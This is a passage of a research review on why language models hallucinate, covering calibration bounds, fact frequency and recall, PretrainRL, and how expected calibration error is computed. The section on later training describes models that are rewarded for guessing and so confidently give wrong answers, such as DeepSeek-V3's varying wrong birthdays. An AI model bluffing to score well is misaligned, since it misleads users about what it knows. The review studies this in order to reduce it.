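2. If the model rejects 10% of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur, calibration requires it to give about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones among them can take up at most *V*/*E* of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest goes to errors.
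3. The share of errors accepted plus the share of truths rejected is twice the error rate on the test, because each kind of statement makes up half of it.

For a person who isn't in the corpus, a sensible model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date. If a fifth of the questions concern such people, the model rejects a fifth of the true statements and gets 10% of the test wrong. Its error rate when generating text is at least 20% minus half a percentage point for *V*/*E*.

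The term *δ* is the difference between the share of the training text that the model gives a probability above the threshold and the corresponding share of its own output. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration, so the bound doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers in a fixed database and declines all other questions. Both would predict ordinary text poorly.

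Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on training text that contained only true facts. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' output that was false rose from almost nothing to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the share of false output could stay below the share of records that appeared only once. They also finetuned language models on invented biographies, and these models made more false statements when more of the biographies appeared only once.

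### Which false answers an audit can reach

A false answer can have at least three causes, and an accuracy audit bears directly on only one of them.

| Cause | What the corpus contains | What an accuracy audit can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a falsehood | Passages that assert it | Find the passages and measure their support ratio |
| The fact was too rare to learn | Few true passages, or none | Nothing, unless it also measures coverage |
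| Later training rewarded guessing | Nothing relevant | Nothing |

Kalai and colleagues treat learned falsehoods as a separate source of error and expect real corpora to produce error rates above their bounds. An auditor can detect rare facts by also measuring relevance, the share of users' questions that the corpus answers. But fixing the problem requires more text, which correcting or deleting false claims doesn't supply.

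Models guess because of how developers train and test them after pretraining. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 30% sure should guess, because it gains 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point, so the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average and the model should decline to answer. AA-Omniscience already removes much of the incentive to guess by deducting points for wrong answers.

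When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This error seems to have two causes combined, since the fact is rare and the model guessed. A model that has learned a myth should give much the same wrong answer each time, so an auditor could repeat a question and then search the corpus for any wrong answer that recurs. Some errors have none of these causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks of several letters, and cleaning the corpus or adding more text would not directly fix that.

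### How frequency affects recall

The theory gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that a corpus repeats. In practice, models need many repetitions to learn a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

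People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. To test whether the number of documents affects accuracy, the team took questions at every level of frequency, deleted all their relevant documents from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and barely changed on those that had few, which the original model mostly got wrong anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the drop in accuracy depended so strongly on frequency.

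The models in that study are old, but the pattern persists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the details matched real publications. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

quality = *σ*(*α* log *P* + *β* log *S* + *γ*)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and *σ* is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, and 74–94% within a single family of models. In a simpler linear version, a tenfold increase in publications was associated with a rise in quality of about 0.08. Among the Llama models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.22. Larger models can therefore partly make up for a topic's rarity. The publication count is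 a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, which the researchers didn't measure. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts appear in a corpus and also found that frequency strongly predicts recall, from early in pretraining.

These results show a drawback of deleting documents to improve accuracy. Suppose three documents state a fact and a filter drops half of all documents, regardless of whether they state it. The fact has a one in eight chance of disappearing and a three in eight chance of remaining in only one document. A strict filter could therefore reduce the number of falsehoods a model learns but increase the number of facts too rare for it to learn.

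### PretrainRL and the case against polluted data

*PretrainRL* claims that factual errors come from imbalanced data, not polluted data, and gives the example of two shoe brands. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. It will then give the wrong colour for Brand B, even though the corpus contains no such error.

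The method tries to push such popular wrong answers down before teaching the right ones:

1. Ask the model many questions of one type and collect the 20 answers it produces most often.
2. Pair the correct answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn from that list.
3. Train the model to prefer the correct answer in each pair, while continuing ordinary next-token training on the correct answers.

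The table gives accuracy on PopQA.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on the correct answers | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |

About two thirds of each gain came from showing the model the correct answers. The rest suggests that suppressing popular wrong answers also helps. However, the researchers trained on PopQA's own questions and describe no separate test set, so the scores may mostly measure memorisation. The smaller model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1, although its MMLU score hardly changed.

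Polluted data may still matter. The researchers didn't measure or alter a pretraining corpus, and used the model's own output to infer which answers were too popular. They cite Kalai and colleagues in support, who prove only that a model trained on clean text would still make errors. Kalai and colleagues also note that models copy errors from their training data.

Imbalance explains errors about obscure facts well, but it is a poor explanation for popular misconceptions. Dolma has tens of thousands of documents on each side of the claim that vaccines cause autism, so neither position is rare. On fluoride and cancer, most of the documents that take a side are wrong. Even if that counts as an imbalance, correcting it would mean removing false documents or adding true ones, which is the usual remedy for pollution. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capital cities separates imbalance from pollution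 more directly. They trained both copies of each model on the same number of extra statements about each country, and the copies trained on false statements learned the false capitals.

### Calculating calibration error

Calibration is the third property that a more accurate corpus might improve, and the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the confidence groups, weighted by group size. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives the formula:

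ECE = Σ (|*Bᵢ*| / *n*) × |accuracy(*Bᵢ*) − confidence(*Bᵢ*)|

*Bᵢ* is a group, |*Bᵢ*| is the number of answers in it, and *n* is the total number of answers. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2 points |

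The calibration error is 9.5 points, but this total doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last. A model can also have a low calibration error and still provide little useful information. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the average annual chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Calibrated to the corpus or to the truth

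In the two theoretical papers, calibration means agreement with the source of the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth, and that a fact is whatever the source can contain. If the source contains myths, a model can be perfectly calibrated to it and still be confidently wrong about the world.

The two example corpora each cover 1,000 facts and have an error rate of 4%. In the first, errors are scattered across all the facts, while in the second, a myth makes up 80% of the statements about each of 50 facts. A model that exactly reproduces how often each statement appears in either corpus is perfectly calibrated to that corpus.

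The first model gives its top answers with 96% confidence and is always right, so its calibration error measured against the truth is 4 points. The second model is 100% confident and always right about 950 facts, but 80% confident and always wrong about the other 50, so its error is also 4 points (5% of 80). The first model is slightly underconfident about everything, while the second is badly overconfident about myths.

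A model's confidence can therefore help a user spot some false answers but not others. When a well-calibrated model guesses an unknown birthday, it assigns the date a probability of 1/365, and a user who could see that number would ignore the answer. But when a model has learned a myth from systematic errors in its training text, the probability it assigns to the myth won't be low enough to alert the user.

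### What later training does to calibration

Both theoretical papers present OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) blamed later training that penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. This is a plausible cause, but the GPT-4 comparison doesn't isolate it, because the later training had several aims.

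The effect also varies between models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures calibration differently, by comparing a model's uncertainty about its own text with how well it predicts human text. Finetuning on instructions seemed to increase calibration error in Llama 3 but reduced it in the other families tested, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

A model can make fewer false statements even as its calibration gets worse. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of their biographies ten times late in finetuning, a small T5 model made about 40% fewer false statements, although its calibration got worse. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model more confident in facts it had been trained on, so it invented facts less often. GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, made more false statements with late repetition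 and only 8–10% fewer with early repetition.

Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a finished chatbot by its behaviour instead of its internal probabilities. An evaluator tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% sure, then raises that threshold and checks whether the model's error rate falls. The test compares confidence with the truth, so a myth that the model states with high confidence would count as an error.

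### Whether more accurate text improves calibration

No published study appears to have varied the accuracy of a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on calibration. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures that included either FineWeb-Edu, which is selected for educational value, or RefinedWeb. They then measured how a model's average confidence correlated with its accuracy across tests.

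On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the results changed direction with model size. FineWeb-Edu raised the smaller model's accuracy by 5.0 points, but the correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the correlation by 0.16. On science questions, it improved accuracy at both sizes, but the correlation got slightly worse.

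This is weak evidence even about educational filtering. The sentence category contains only four tests, so one unusual score can change the correlation a lot. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform overconfidence. A model whose confidence was 20 points too high on every test would have a correlation of 1 but a calibration error of 20 points.

Other studies vary other properties of the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found no significant difference in calibration error between models trained with and without labels, but its text came from artificial grammars and its labels didn't indicate reliability. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) varied the proportion of AI-generated text and found that calibration got worse before accuracy did. Calibration and accuracy can evidently change separately, so the factuality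 scores from filtering experiments can't show how filtering affected calibration.

Researchers could answer this question with little extra work by also recording how confident the models are in each answer in the targeted experiment on 400 misconceptions. They would need many answers in each confidence group. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 70% confidence, the number it gets right will typically differ from the expected 14 by one or two by chance, which looks like a calibration error of about 8 points. With 200 answers in the group, the apparent error shrinks to less than 3 points.
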